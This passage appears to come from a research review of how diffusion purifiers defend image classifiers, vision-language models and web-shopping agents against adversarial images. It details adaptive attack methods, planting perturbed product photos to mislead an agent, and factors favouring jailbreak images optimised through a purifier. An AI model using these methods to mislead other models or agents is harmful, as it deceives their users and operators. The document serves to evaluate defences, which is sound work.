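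The corrections made less difference under the old single-run rule. Kassis and colleagues got 48.1% for DiffPure, well below the 62.1% that Liu and colleagues reported in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), but no lower than the results of Lee and Kim or Kang and colleagues. Much of the fall from 46% to 17% therefore comes from the stricter count. That count is fair for a spam or phishing filter, where attackers can retry as often as they like, but less fair for a system that blocks a user after a few failures. It also includes some mistakes the purifier would make without an attacker.

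Kassis and colleagues propose that defenders take a majority vote over several purifications of each image. The vote makes retries much less useful, because an image that fools one run in ten would fool a majority of ten runs only about once in 7,000 tries. Under this rule, DiffPure kept 39.5% robust accuracy and GDMP kept 16.8%.

Kassis and colleagues also offer a theorem showing that an adaptive attack's gradient optimises the whole purification process. They interpret it as proof that the attack takes control of the denoising network and makes it generate adversarial images. But the gradient result holds for any differentiable random step in front of a classifier, and it doesn't establish how far an attacker can get within a given budget, so the case against DiffPure depends on the experiments.

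### Smooth changes that noise doesn't hide

Ordinary attacks change each pixel almost independently of its neighbours, and the purifier's noise covers such changes well. Kassis and colleagues tested low-frequency changes, which vary smoothly across neighbouring pixels. They replaced the ℓ∞ budget with a limit of 0.05 on the perceptual distance LPIPS, a threshold that earlier work on image watermarks had linked to invisible changes.

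Even with a majority vote, DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to 0% with all three ImageNet classifiers and to about 3% on CIFAR-10. *TARO* (2026), which presents a new defence, also reports that this attack reduced the robust accuracy of a version of DiffPure and of a single-step denoiser to 0% on CIFAR-10.

These figures aren't comparable with results at 8/255, because the attacker can change individual pixels by more. They aren't evidence for adversarial training either, since robust accuracy was 0.8% when Kassis and colleagues used DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier. The figures do show that the intuition behind purification, that noise drowns out a small perturbation, fails for changes that cover large areas but are hardly visible.

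### Is the randomness doing the work?

Liu and colleagues responded to the falling robustness figures by arguing that purification works mainly because it is random. On this view, it protects the classifier because the attacker can't predict what any given run will do to an image, even though the purifier doesn't reliably return an attacked image to its original state.

Several results support the first half of that claim. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compares how purifiers respond to small changes in different parts of an image, and finds that they often suppress or redirect a perturbation but seldom restore the original response. Kassis and colleagues likewise attribute the robustness DiffPure keeps under a majority vote to its randomness.

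The size of the benefit from random denoising is less certain. The DiffPure paper found a gap of 31 points between random and deterministic denoising, using adjoint gradients. In a similar comparison with better gradients, Lee and Kim found a gap of 8 points at a noise level of 0.1 and none at 0.2. Both the random and deterministic versions still add random noise at the start, so this doesn't test a purifier without any randomness. The smaller gaps do suggest that much of the original gap came from the attack being poorly suited to random denoising.

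The dispute matters because randomness can help in two ways. Noise can mask a perturbation, which is a lasting benefit as long as the perturbation is small enough. It can also make the attacker's gradients unreliable, but an attacker can overcome this by averaging over more runs. A purifier that relies mostly on the second effect will look less robust as attackers get more computing power.

Kassis and colleagues suggest that keeping the details of the denoising process private could make the second kind last. Lee and Kim's results give reason to doubt this. When they built attacks with one denoising method and tested them on a purifier that used another, robust accuracy rose by only about two to three points.

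### Redesigned purifiers

Other defenders changed the purifier. Lee and Kim's own version cleans the image eight times, with little noise in the early rounds and more in the later ones, and combines ten such runs. On CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy from 46.8% to 55.8% with the smaller classifier. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, its robust accuracy was 49.7%, compared with 34.3% for DiffPure and 60.9% for the best adversarially trained classifier Lee and Kim considered.

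*ADBM* (2024) trains the diffusion model to map noised adversarial images back to their clean originals. The paper also argues that earlier tests of DiffPure were inadequate and introduces a stronger one that uses full gradients and many EOT runs. Because it is trained on attacks, the purifier may depend on having seen similar ones, a problem that purification was supposed to avoid.

MimicDiffusion departed furthest from the original design. It generates a new image from pure noise and uses the incoming image only as guidance. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was above 92%, higher than almost any clean accuracy for DiffPure. Kassis and colleagues traced this to a missing gradient. The output depends on the incoming pixels only through the guidance, which itself contains a gradient, and standard software doesn't differentiate through gradients by default. With the missing gradient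 included, robust accuracy on the two classifiers was 25.8% and 27.7% under a majority vote across runs, and 2.7% and 4.3% when a single wrong run counted as a failure.

In its developers' tests, TARO stayed substantially more robust than DiffPure under the low-frequency attack, including when the attacker built the images against DiffPure and transferred them. This could be an advance, but DiffPure and MimicDiffusion also did well in their own developers' adaptive tests, so the result needs confirmation from other researchers trying to break TARO.

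### How to tell whether an adaptive test is strong enough

A common check is to compare the gradient-based attack with weaker ones. If an attack that only queries the model does better, the gradients must be faulty. DiffPure's original evaluation passes this check. Its accuracy was 70.6% under adjoint gradients, 81% under BPDA, and about 83% under two attacks that use no gradients. The 70.6% estimate was still some 24 points too high, so passing the check is little evidence that an evaluation is sound.

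Evaluators can also look for signs that the attack is stuck. In their study of web agents, Lin and colleagues ran their adaptive attack three times as long to see whether accuracy kept falling. They also checked that accuracy didn't rise when the attacker had a larger budget. A larger budget can't make an optimal attacker worse, so a rise would show that the optimisation had failed.

It also helps to vary the attacker's model of the purifier, because an exact copy doesn't always give the strongest attack. When Lee and Kim's defence cleaned an image five times in a row, attacks that assumed three rounds succeeded more often than those that assumed all five, probably because shorter chains give cleaner gradients. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) similarly tests an attacker and a defender that add different amounts of noise, and treats this as a harder test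 than the matched attack.

### Purifiers and adversarial training now

The table gives DiffPure's robust accuracy in percent, under an attack budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The last row shows adversarially trained classifiers without a purifier, tested with AutoAttack. Lee and Kim reported the CIFAR-10 figures, and DiffPure's developers reported the ImageNet figures.

| Evaluation | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, WideResNet-50-2 | ImageNet, DeiT-S |
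|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure's developers | 70.6 | 71.3 | 40.9 | 44.4 | 43.2 |
| Lee and Kim | 46.8 | 51.1 | 38.7 | – | – |
| Kang and colleagues | 46.9 | 45.3 | 28.1 | 31.3 | 32.8 |
| Kassis and colleagues, any wrong run counts | 30.9 | 17.2 | – | 12.1 | 21.1 |
| Kassis and colleagues, majority vote | – | 39.5 | – | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| Adversarial training, no purifier | 63.4 | 66.6 | 37.9 | 39.3 | 35.5 |

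For a DiffPure system that votes over several runs, the best estimate of accuracy under attack is about 40% on CIFAR-10 and 30% to 33% on ImageNet. With 256 test images, the margin of error is about six points. These figures are upper bounds and apply only to perturbations within the ℓ∞ budget.

Adversarial training is therefore well ahead on CIFAR-10, by about 27 points with the larger classifier, and leads by 3 to 10 points on ImageNet. The adversarially trained classifiers in the table date from 2021 or earlier, so the purifier would trail the best current ones by even more.

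Combining purification with adversarial training doesn't seem to help against pixel-level attacks. The DiffPure paper reported that its purifier made an adversarially trained classifier more robust, but Lee and Kim found the opposite when they attacked with better gradients. One such classifier had 69.0% robust accuracy on its own, 58.2% behind a purifier with a noise level of 0.1, and 53.0% at 0.2. The purifier gives the attacker another network to exploit and blurs the input to a classifier that was already fairly robust.

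The purifier's remaining advantage over adversarial training is accuracy on unattacked images. On ImageNet, DiffPure with a majority vote reached 77.0% with WideResNet-50-2 and 77.3% with DeiT-S, while the adversarially trained versions reached 68.5% and 66.5%. A developer who rarely faces adaptive attackers might reasonably accept weaker protection in exchange for nine to eleven points of accuracy.

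## Do purifiers for vision-language models hold against attackers who plan for them?

Purifiers in front of VLMs have not yet faced attacks like those that cut DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 71% to about 46%. DiffCAP held up well when Fu and colleagues attacked it with knowledge of how it works, but the attack was weak. *PureProof* (CVPR 2026) reports an attack that often misleads VLMs behind a diffusion purifier, even though the attacker can see neither the model nor the purifier. Both attacks aim to make models misread images, and as of October 2026 nobody seems to have published a test of jailbreak images optimised through a diffusion purifier.

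### DiffCAP's adaptive test

Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP on 100 random images per dataset, with an attack budget of 8/255. They treated DiffCAP as the VLM's first layer, so each of the attack's 50 steps ran the real purifier, including the rule that decides when to stop adding noise. To compute the gradient, they used BPDA with the identity as a stand-in, which treats DiffCAP as if it returned its input unchanged. A second version also used EOT, averaging the gradient over three random runs of the purifier.

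The table gives CIDEr scores for the two captioning datasets, COCO and Flickr30k, and percent accuracy for the two question sets. Every column except the first shows results with DiffCAP.

| Model and dataset | No attack, no purifier | No attack | Attack unaware of DiffCAP | Identity gradient | Identity gradient, three runs averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo, COCO | 90.1 | 92.4 | 91.1 | 79.9 | 83.4 |
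| OpenFlamingo, Flickr30k | 63.9 | 62.7 | 60.5 | 50.6 | 56.5 |
| OpenFlamingo, TextVQA | 23.1 | 18.6 | 17.6 | 18.2 | 16.0 |
| OpenFlamingo, VQAv2 | 46.2 | 47.1 | 44.6 | 44.5 | 39.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, COCO | 125.9 | 122.2 | 123.4 | 115.9 | 114.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Flickr30k | 81.7 | 78.0 | 76.2 | 73.4 | 74.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, TextVQA | 36.9 | 25.1 | 22.7 | 24.3 | 21.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, VQAv2 | 74.3 | 69.9 | 67.5 | 65.4 | 66.9 |

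Fu and colleagues report worst losses of 13.3 points for a single run (OpenFlamingo's captions on Flickr30k) and 15.2 points with averaging (LLaVA's answers on TextVQA). They measure both from the undefended model's score on unattacked images, so each figure combines the loss from the purifier with the loss from the attack. On TextVQA, DiffCAP alone lowers LLaVA's score by 11.8 points, and the attack lowers it by only another 3.4. On Flickr30k, DiffCAP lowers OpenFlamingo's score by 1.2 points and the attack lowers it by another 12.1. No attack in the table lowers a score by more than 12.5 points beyond the purifier's own effect. Without DiffCAP, an ordinary attack at the same budget lowered LLaVA's COCO score from 125.9 to 11.3.

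### What an identity gradient misses

By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker needs is

$$\nabla_x\,L\big(f(P(x))\big)=J_P(x)^{\top}\,g,\qquad g=\nabla_{P(x)}\,L\big(f(P(x))\big).$$

Here $J_P$ is the matrix of derivatives of the purifier's output with respect to its input, and $g$ is the gradient at the purified image. The identity version uses $g$ alone. This would be harmless if the purifier preserved every small change to its input, but purifiers are designed to remove some of those changes.

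Suppose an attacker could add two patterns, a fine texture $u$ and a broad shading $v$, each of which moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount. Per unit that reaches the model, the texture lowers the loss by 10 and the shading by 2. The purifier lets through 5% of the texture and 80% of the shading, so each unit the attacker adds lowers the loss by 0.5 for the texture and 1.6 for the shading, and the attacker should use the shading. The identity gradient is proportional to $10u+2v$, which has the same sign as $u$ at every pixel. Because PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, it puts its whole budget into the texture, which the purifier mostly removes. The true gradient, $0.5u+1.6v$, has the same sign as $v$ at every pixel, so with it PGD would put the whole budget into the shading.

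The example is artificial, but smooth changes over large areas reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy on ImageNet classifiers to zero. Using the identity for the purifier's gradient also leaves out the effect of any rule the purifier follows. Fu and colleagues write that their attack fully exploits knowledge of DiffCAP's stopping rule and threshold. The attack does run the rule at every step, but its gradient contains no information about the rule, so it can't guide the attack toward small changes that would make the purifier stop adding noise too early.

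Some of the results suggest that the attack was following poor directions. An attacker who knows the purifier can always use the image made without that knowledge, so a sound adaptive attack should never do worse than an unaware one. On TextVQA, the identity gradient did slightly worse than the unaware attack against both models. Averaging over three runs should also strengthen the attack, but the models' scores were higher with it in four of the eight rows. With 100 images per dataset, a difference of a point or two means little, but a strong attack would have shown a more consistent gain.

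Fu and colleagues also report scores for the adaptive attacks without DiffCAP, presumably from showing the same images directly to the model. LLaVA scored 21.9 on COCO without the purifier and 115.9 with it, so the attack was effective against LLaVA itself but did little to get past DiffCAP.

The DiffCAP paper attributes the method's resistance to its per-image noise level, on the grounds that this makes simple gradient approximations ineffective. But the paper's comparison with DiffPure, which uses a fixed noise level, suggests another explanation. On COCO captioning with LLaVA, DiffCAP scored 11.9 points higher than DiffPure (noise level 0.075) under an attack unaware of the purifier at 4/255, and 11.7 points higher under the identity-gradient attack at 8/255. Since the lead barely changed, DiffPure must have withstood the adaptive attack about as well as DiffCAP did. On image classifiers,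 DiffPure also looked strong under an identity-gradient attack until Lee and Kim attacked it with better gradients.

### Fifty steps and three runs

The attack also ran for only fifty steps, half as many as Fu and colleagues used in the first stage of their main attacks, which did not account for the purifier. Three runs do little to average out the purifier's randomness: for the noisy gradient in the classifier example above, they lower the share of wrong signs only from 42% to 36%.

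The test was small because adaptive attacks on large VLMs take so long. At about 1.1 seconds per purification, 50 steps with three purifications each take nearly three minutes per image, or about 37 hours for all 800 combinations of model and image on one processor. This limits evaluators much more than attackers, who may need only one image. Qi and colleagues optimized their jailbreak image for 5,000 steps, then used it with many different requests. Running DiffCAP ten times per step for that many steps would take about 15 hours. Computing gradients through the denoiser would take several times longer, but still only days on one rented processor.

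An attacker can also work without gradients by sending images to the complete system and adjusting them based on its answers. Every query then passes through the purifier, whether or not the attacker knows it is there. Fu and colleagues ran a query-based attack on MiniGPT-4, and DiffCAP brought the result back to about the level of unattacked images. They don't report whether the queries passed through DiffCAP while the attack was refining its images. If they didn't, this was another test against an unaware attacker.

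DiffCAP's adaptive test therefore shows that the most obvious shortcut around the purifier doesn't work well. Few developers of purifiers for VLMs have run even this kind of test. The robustness measured this way is an upper bound on DiffCAP's true robustness, and nobody knows how much lower the true value is.

### PureProof: attacking a purifier the attacker can't see

The attacker in *PureProof* has no access to the VLM or the purifier, and needs only to suspect that some diffusion purifier is in use. The attacker optimises the image to make the VLM describe it as something else, using a public diffusion model in place of the purifier and public CLIP encoders in place of the VLM's own. In one example, GPT-5 described an unaltered photo as a green chameleon on a leaf, but described the attacked version as a bathroom sink area both before and after DiffPure had cleaned it.

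The tests covered five open models (LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6, MiniGPT-4, Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL) and two commercial models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both with reasoning on. The purifiers were DiffPure at a noise level of 0.15, its guided variant GDMP, and LM, which adjusts an image in a few steps to make it more probable under a diffusion model.

The supplement to *PureProof* compares PureProof's attack with one built on DiffGrad, a tool from classifier research that computes reliable gradients through a purifier's whole denoising chain. Both attacks used substitutes. The table shows how closely the VLM's answer matched the attacker's text after purification, first for the DiffGrad attack and then for PureProof.

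| Model | DiffPure | GDMP | LM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.49 → 0.62 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.47 → 0.55 | 0.46 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.57 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.36 → 0.45 | 0.36 → 0.41 | 0.34 → 0.46 |

These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. On a similar measure, Fu and colleagues found that MiniGPT-4 scored 0.42 on unattacked images and 0.73 under a targeted attack with no purifier, though they used different pictures and target texts. PureProof's 0.55 with DiffPure would fall a little under halfway between those two scores.

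Success counts give a clearer picture, but they come from a third-party summary of *PureProof*. According to the summary, open models gave the attacker's full description of the purified image in roughly a tenth to a quarter of attempts, and the two commercial models did so in about a tenth. Counting partly misled answers raises the share to about three quarters or more. Earlier attacks that took no account of purifiers never fully succeeded in these tests. The abstract of *PureProof* also says that diffusion purification effectively blocks existing attacks, which agrees with the grey-box results of Fu and colleagues.

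The looser count may overstate the attack's success. At a noise level of 0.15, DiffPure itself damages pictures enough to cause some wrong descriptions, and a judge might count a few of those as partial successes. According to the summary, the best competing attack had no full successes on most of the models but scored about 20% to 40% on the looser count.

"Without access" also needs some qualification. The DiffPure and GDMP purifiers in these tests used a public diffusion model, Guided Diffusion, which the summary also lists as the attacker's substitute model. This match doesn't seem to explain the attack's success, because all three open models in the table were misled more by attacked images cleaned with LM, which uses a different diffusion model. Another advantage was that some of the attack's settings were chosen by testing them against DiffPure itself.

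Other test conditions made the attack harder than it would be in practice. The noise level of 0.15 is twice what Fu and colleagues used when they put DiffPure in front of LLaVA, and a developer who needs small print to stay legible would want even less. But the attack's budget was 16/255 according to the summary, double that of DiffCAP's adaptive test, so the two results can't be compared directly. *PureProof* doesn't report a test of DiffCAP.

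The attack weakens one argument for purifiers, that a company can protect its system by keeping the purifier's details private. An attacker who guesses only the general type of defence can sometimes mislead a commercial model. Secrecy probably still helps against an attacker who needs one exact output, since full success was uncommon.

However, an attack that makes a model misdescribe an image is little evidence that a jailbreak would also succeed, because jailbreak images have mostly failed to transfer between models even without a purifier.

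### Defences that no one has attacked adaptively

DiffPure-VLM is the most developed purifier-based defence against jailbreak images. In its main experiments, Wang and colleagues optimised the attacked images against the VLM alone and purified them afterwards. The tests of DiffPure inside BlueSuffix and the 40-request jailbreak check of DiffCAP also used images made without taking the purifier into account.

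This leaves a central assumption of DiffPure-VLM untested. The system relies on the purifier to turn the perturbation into something like random noise, which the fine-tuned VLM tolerates. An adaptive attacker would look for a perturbation that the purifier doesn't turn into such noise, and the fine-tuned model has little defence against one. On the fine-tuned MiniGPT-4, random noise raised the toxicity rate only from 16.0% to 16.5%, while an optimised image without a purifier raised it to 53.7%. The low rates after purification therefore depend almost entirely on the diffusion step, which attacks with stronger gradients have undermined on classifiers.

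CoDefend, the purifier trained on attacked images, is in a similar position, although its tests concern misread images. In their June 2026 survey, Alotaibi and Ahmed found no published adaptive attack on it, and write that such defence papers "stand unaudited". They propose CoDefend as a natural target for the attack Kang and colleagues ran on DiffPure by passing gradients back through the whole denoising chain. CoDefend may be easier to attack than DiffPure, because its network receives the image without added noise to cover the perturbation.

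Their finding doesn't prove that no such attack exists. The survey is a narrative review that concentrates on language models and deliberately leaves out most image purifiers. *PureProof* isn't among the ten VLM papers in its catalogue. But the survey also proposes scoring every attack on how well it survives a purifier or filter, and finds that papers report this only sporadically, which suggests the omission isn't limited to one defence.

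Would a jailbreak optimised through a purifier succeed? Several things favour the attacker:

- The perturbation doesn't have to be subtle, so it can use the broad patterns that purifiers tend to preserve.
- One image can serve many requests, which justifies a long optimisation.
- If a service allows retries, the image has to get through the purifier only occasionally.

To attack a vision-language model behind a purifier, the attacker needs a gradient through both the purifier and the language model, and the image has to steer a whole answer despite random changes that differ from run to run. The attacker doesn't have that gradient for a closed model, and the poor transfer of jailbreak images between models is probably better protection there than the purifier. A service that runs an open model behind a public diffusion model is more exposed, because an attacker can download both and test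 the attack in advance.

### How far a robustness claim reaches

"Robust to adaptive attacks" can mean that a defense survived anything from a 50-step attack with an identity gradient to weeks of work by an independent group. The evidence for DiffCAP supports only the narrower claim that, at budgets up to 8/255, it preserves most of a VLM's accuracy at captioning and question answering against attackers who ignore it or who use the simplest shortcut, an identity gradient. At 16/255, DiffCAP has results only against attackers who ignore it. Any claim that DiffPure protects a VLM from targeted misdescription now has to exclude attackers who expect a purifier.

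Attacks that ignore the purifier also make comparisons between defences unreliable. DiffCAP's lead over the adversarially trained encoders FARE and TeCoA was measured with such attacks, and on image classifiers a similar lead for DiffPure disappeared once researchers attacked it properly. Nobody has run the matching experiment on captioning or question answering, so developers who expect determined attackers have no sound basis yet for preferring either kind of defence. However, researchers have attacked a diffusion purifier directly in one small adaptive test on agents that read web pages.

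## Does purification protect agents that read web pages and text in images?

Purification partially protects agents that read web pages and text in images. A diffusion purifier kept a shopping agent's accuracy at 85% to 88% against attackers who didn't know about it, even when the perturbations were plainly visible. When attackers optimised through the purifier, accuracy fell to 57.5%, and a stronger attack could lower it further. On photographs of text, the purifier did tolerable damage for one of the two models tested, but only when it worked at the image's full size. For the other model, the damage was heavy even at full size.

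These results come from AgenticPure, a test protocol in a preprint by Lin and colleagues, who describe it as the first study of purification for agents. Its attacks all make the agent pick the wrong product or misread text, and none is a jailbreak.

### A shop page and a photograph

The agent runs on Qwen3-VL-8B and has two tasks. In the first, it sees a 960 by 540 pixel shop page with a product name in the search box and five product cards. Each card has a 176 by 176 pixel photo above a product number, a price and a rating, and the agent must give the number of the matching product. The attacker controls the photo on one wrong card, as a dishonest seller would, and wants the agent to choose it. The perturbation may reach 64/255.

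In the second task, the agent answers a question about the text in a TextVQA photograph. The attacker may change the whole image by up to 8/255 and only needs the answer to be wrong.

Lin and colleagues measured how much accuracy purification loses on clean inputs, using 200 unattacked pages and 250 TextVQA questions, and measured accuracy under attack on 60 pages. They then repeated the main comparisons on held-out pages and questions.

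To compare a purifier fairly with JPEG or added noise, they first measured how much the purifier lowered performance on clean inputs. They then ran each simple transformation on the same inputs at many strengths, and chose the strength that lowered performance the most without exceeding the purifier's drop. For a purifier that lowered performance by 3.0 points on shop pages, this gave JPEG at quality 60, colours rounded to three bits, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

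The matching is only approximate. JPEG lowered the score by 3.0 points at quality 60 but by 4.0 at the milder quality 75. The difference is probably chance, since each page is worth half a point. This doesn't affect the main conclusion, because the diffusion purifier also beat every stronger setting of the low-compute transformations.

### Two purifiers that adjust the noise

Lin and colleagues tested DiffCAP and two purifiers designed for image classifiers. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, argue that uniform noise damages parts of the picture that don't need cleaning. Their purifier, DC, uses the classifier's internal activations to find the pixels it responds to most, and adds more noise there:

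$$x(t_l,t_s)=M\odot x(t_l)+(1-M)\odot x(t_s).$$

$M$ is 1 for the selected pixels and 0 elsewhere, $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and $x(t)$ is the image noised to level $t$. For ImageNet photographs, $t_l$ is 0.4 and $t_s$ is 0.2.

As it denoises from level 0.4 to 0.2, the diffusion model rebuilds only the selected pixels, and the purifier fills in the rest with freshly noised copies of the incoming image. Below 0.2, the model denoises the whole image. The rebuilt areas can clash with their surroundings, so the purifier repeatedly adds a little noise and removes it again. Pei and colleagues replaced these repetitions with one larger jump, which cut time and memory by about 90%.

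*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SSNI, a method that adjusts the noise level to each image. It uses the length of the score, a vector that points in the direction in which an image becomes more probable. A long score suggests that the image is unusual. SSNI treats this as a sign of tampering and purifies the image more heavily. Sun and colleagues report that SSNI improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

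For the agent, DC selected the 15% of the page that triggered the strongest response in the VLM's image encoder, and SSNI chose a level for each tile.

### Shrinking the image destroys the text

DC's diffusion model accepts only 256-by-256 images, so the official pipeline shrinks whatever it receives. In a photograph 1,024 pixels wide, a letter 16 pixels wide shrinks to 4 pixels before the purifier adds any noise. On a shop page shrunk to 256 by 256, each product photo is about 47 by 83 pixels.

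Lin and colleagues instead purified the full-size image in overlapping tiles. Shrinking the image lowered the TextVQA score by 35.7 points, and tiling lowered it by 4.0. The drops from shrinking and tiling were 16.5 and 3.0 points on shop pages, and 41.5 and 5.9 points on 1,000 held-out TextVQA questions.

Part of the TextVQA gap comes from the number of random purifier runs the agent voted over. The tiled version lost 4.0 points when the agent voted over 20 purified copies, while the shrunken version used eight. A single tiled run lost 10.8 points on average, so the shrinking itself accounts for at least 25 points of the difference.

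The combining rule can also distort comparisons between purifiers. The 200-step and four-step versions of DC differ by only 0.6 points on TextVQA when both are measured by averaging single runs. The 200-step version's loss of 11.4 points was measured that way, over four runs, but the four-step version's loss of 4.0 points was not. Twenty runs of the 200-step version would take about 21 minutes per photograph. On shop pages, the agent instead averaged the scores it gave each product number over four purified copies and chose the number with the highest average.

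Lin and colleagues report that shrinking images also does harm on a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where it lowered the TextVQA score by 58.8 points. Tiling reduced that loss by 32.3 points, but the tiled DC purifier still lowered the score by about 26.5 points, far too much for an agent that has to read. DC's high noise levels are the likely cause of the remaining drop, since SSNI and DiffCAP, also tiled, lowered the score by only 2.1 and 0.1 points.

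Four-step DC protected reading against 8/255 attacks. On 126 photographs that Qwen3-VL-8B had mostly read correctly, accuracy under attack was 22.8% without a defence, 60.6% with DiffCAP, 84.7% with SSNI and 87.6% with DC.

JPEG's results depended on which quality settings the attacker had prepared for. Against perturbations built to survive qualities 60 to 95, JPEG at quality 20 kept 66.9%. After Lin and colleagues added a perturbation built for qualities 10 to 95, it kept 57.1%. The added perturbation was not tuned specifically to quality 20.

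A purifier that keeps small print legible also preserves text that an attacker adds to an image. When Seip and Hein pasted the words "Choose this product" onto a product photo, Qwen3-VL chose that product 43.2% of the time, up from 19.5%.

### Perturbations built to survive a website

Shopping sites usually resize and recompress the photos that sellers upload, which can destroy a fragile perturbation. Lin and colleagues simulated this by halving the photo's width and height, saving it as a JPEG at quality 75, and enlarging it again.

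The attack used eight perturbed photos for each page, all made against the undefended agent. Three were web-hardened, meaning that the optimisation averaged over random JPEG compression, rescaling, noise and blur. The other five used smooth, low-frequency patterns. Without a defence, at least one web-hardened photo made the agent choose the attacker's product on 37 of 60 pages, or on 31 after the simulated website processed the photos. The smooth patterns worked on 41 pages before that processing and on 2 after it.

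The table shows robust accuracy in percent, with each defence scored on the most damaging photo for each page.

| Defence | Clean cost, points | All eight photos | Web-hardened photos only | After the simulated website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 68.3 |
| Three bits per colour | 3.0 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 66.7 |
| Noise, standard deviation 8 | 2.5 | 30.0 | 33.8 | 65.8 |
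| DC, four steps | 3.0 | 87.5 | 85.0 | 90.8 |
| DC, 200 steps | 3.0 | 88.3 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| DC, four steps, shrunken page | 16.5 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 80.0 |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 88.3 |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 30.0 | 31.7 | 60.0 |

Against web-hardened photos, four-step DC kept 85.0% and the best matched low-compute transformation kept 40.0%. With only 60 pages, the 95% interval for this 45-point gap is 31 to 56 points. DC scored slightly higher against all eight photos than against three of them, presumably because the purifier is random. On 273 held-out pages, DC kept 83.2% and the low-compute transformations kept at most 44.0%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the gap was 50 points.

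Even JPEG at quality 10, the most robust low-compute setting, kept only 68.3%, and it lowered performance on clean images by 7.5 points. DiffCAP did about as well as JPEG at quality 95, the mildest JPEG setting, which kept 28.3%. Both lowered performance on clean images by 1.0 point.

When sellers couldn't avoid the simulated website, it weakened their attacks so much that SSNI nearly matched DC, and DC's lead over JPEG at quality 60 shrank to 22.5 points. On the 31 pages where an attack still worked after processing, DC kept 83.9%, while the matched low-compute transformations kept at most 45.2%.

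JPEG also worked well on these pages against PRAC, the shopping attack at 8/255. When Lin and colleagues ran that attack, the agent was 95.0% to 96.7% accurate with the JPEG and blur settings they tested. With the same settings, it was 28.3% to 31.7% accurate against the web-hardened photos.

The 200-step purifier took 45.57 seconds per run on a shop page, compared with 1.05 seconds for the four-step purifier, but was no more robust.

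### Why estimating the attack didn't help

DC estimates where to purify and SSNI estimates how strongly, but neither estimate improved robustness on the shop pages. A single noise level for the whole page did the work, as the results for fixed levels show:

| Fixed noise level | Clean cost, points | Robust accuracy, all eight photos |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.4 | 27.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 51.7% |
| 0.175 | 2.5 | 75.0% |
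| 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% |
| 0.3 | 7.0 | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 15.5 | 81.7% |

Most of the gain comes between diffusion times 0.1 and 0.2, which is also where the noise on the standard schedule grows larger than a 64/255 perturbation. By 0.4, the purifier damages the product photos too much.

DC adds noise at level 0.2 even outside its selected area, which is enough to defeat most of these attacks. Removing the selection lowered robust accuracy on held-out pages by 1.6 points, with an interval from −0.7 to 4.0. Selecting the whole page lowered clean accuracy by 8.5 points without improving robustness.

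Purifying only part of the page also offered little benefit. When Lin and colleagues blanked the photo of the requested product, the agent's accuracy fell to 21%, about what guessing among five products would give. Purifying only the product photos reduced accuracy as much as purifying the whole page. Purifying everything else barely reduced it, because the agent's choice doesn't depend on the header and background.

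An attack confined to the letter strokes in TextVQA photographs succeeded on 64% of images, while an attack on an equal area without text succeeded on 5%. The purifier therefore most needs to clean the same pixels that the model needs intact to read the text.

SSNI failed for a different reason. Its noise estimate barely rises for broad, smooth perturbations. On held-out pages, a fixed noise level of 0.175 was 17.9 points more robust than SSNI, with the same loss of performance on clean pages.

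The estimate may be adequate for faint perturbations, since SSNI did nearly as well as DC on the 8/255 text attacks and reduced clean accuracy slightly less.

### Attacking through the purifier

An adaptive seller knows the defence and optimises the photo through it. Lin and colleagues gave this attacker the exact page, including the positions of the products. The attack started from one of the existing perturbed photos and ran for 60 steps. It computed exact gradients through every denoising step, averaged them over two random runs, and used BPDA only for JPEG. This is a much stronger attack than the identity-gradient test of DiffCAP.

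The table gives robust accuracy in percent. "Stronger DC" raises the noise level outside the selected area from 0.2 to 0.3, which increases the loss of clean accuracy from 3.0 to 5.3 points.

| Defence | Pages | Attacker unaware of the defence | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC, four steps | 60 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
| Stronger DC, four steps | 60 | 89.2 | 80.8 |
| Fixed noise level 0.2 | 60 | 85.0 | 50.8 |
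| JPEG, quality 60 | 60 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Noise, standard deviation 16 | 60 | 39.6 | 12.1 |
| SSNI | 20 | 45.0 | 30.0 |
| DiffCAP | 20 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

Under adaptive attack, JPEG and plain noise lost most of their protection, and DiffCAP, which was already weak, fell to 10.0%. The other diffusion purifiers kept more than half of their accuracy. All the adaptive figures for diffusion are upper bounds, because the attacker's gradients have to pass through every denoising step and through fresh noise, so an attack may fail only because the optimisation went badly.

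The study's own checks show that these bounds may be loose. On 20 pages, Lin and colleagues continued the attack to 180 steps and added a restart. Accuracy with a fixed level of 0.2 fell from 95.0% to 80.0%, so 60 steps had not been enough. DC's accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 95.0%, but it was 57.5% in the main test. Either the attack barely worked on these 20 pages or the check scored fewer perturbations per page, so the small drop is weak evidence of how much further accuracy might fall where the attack does work.

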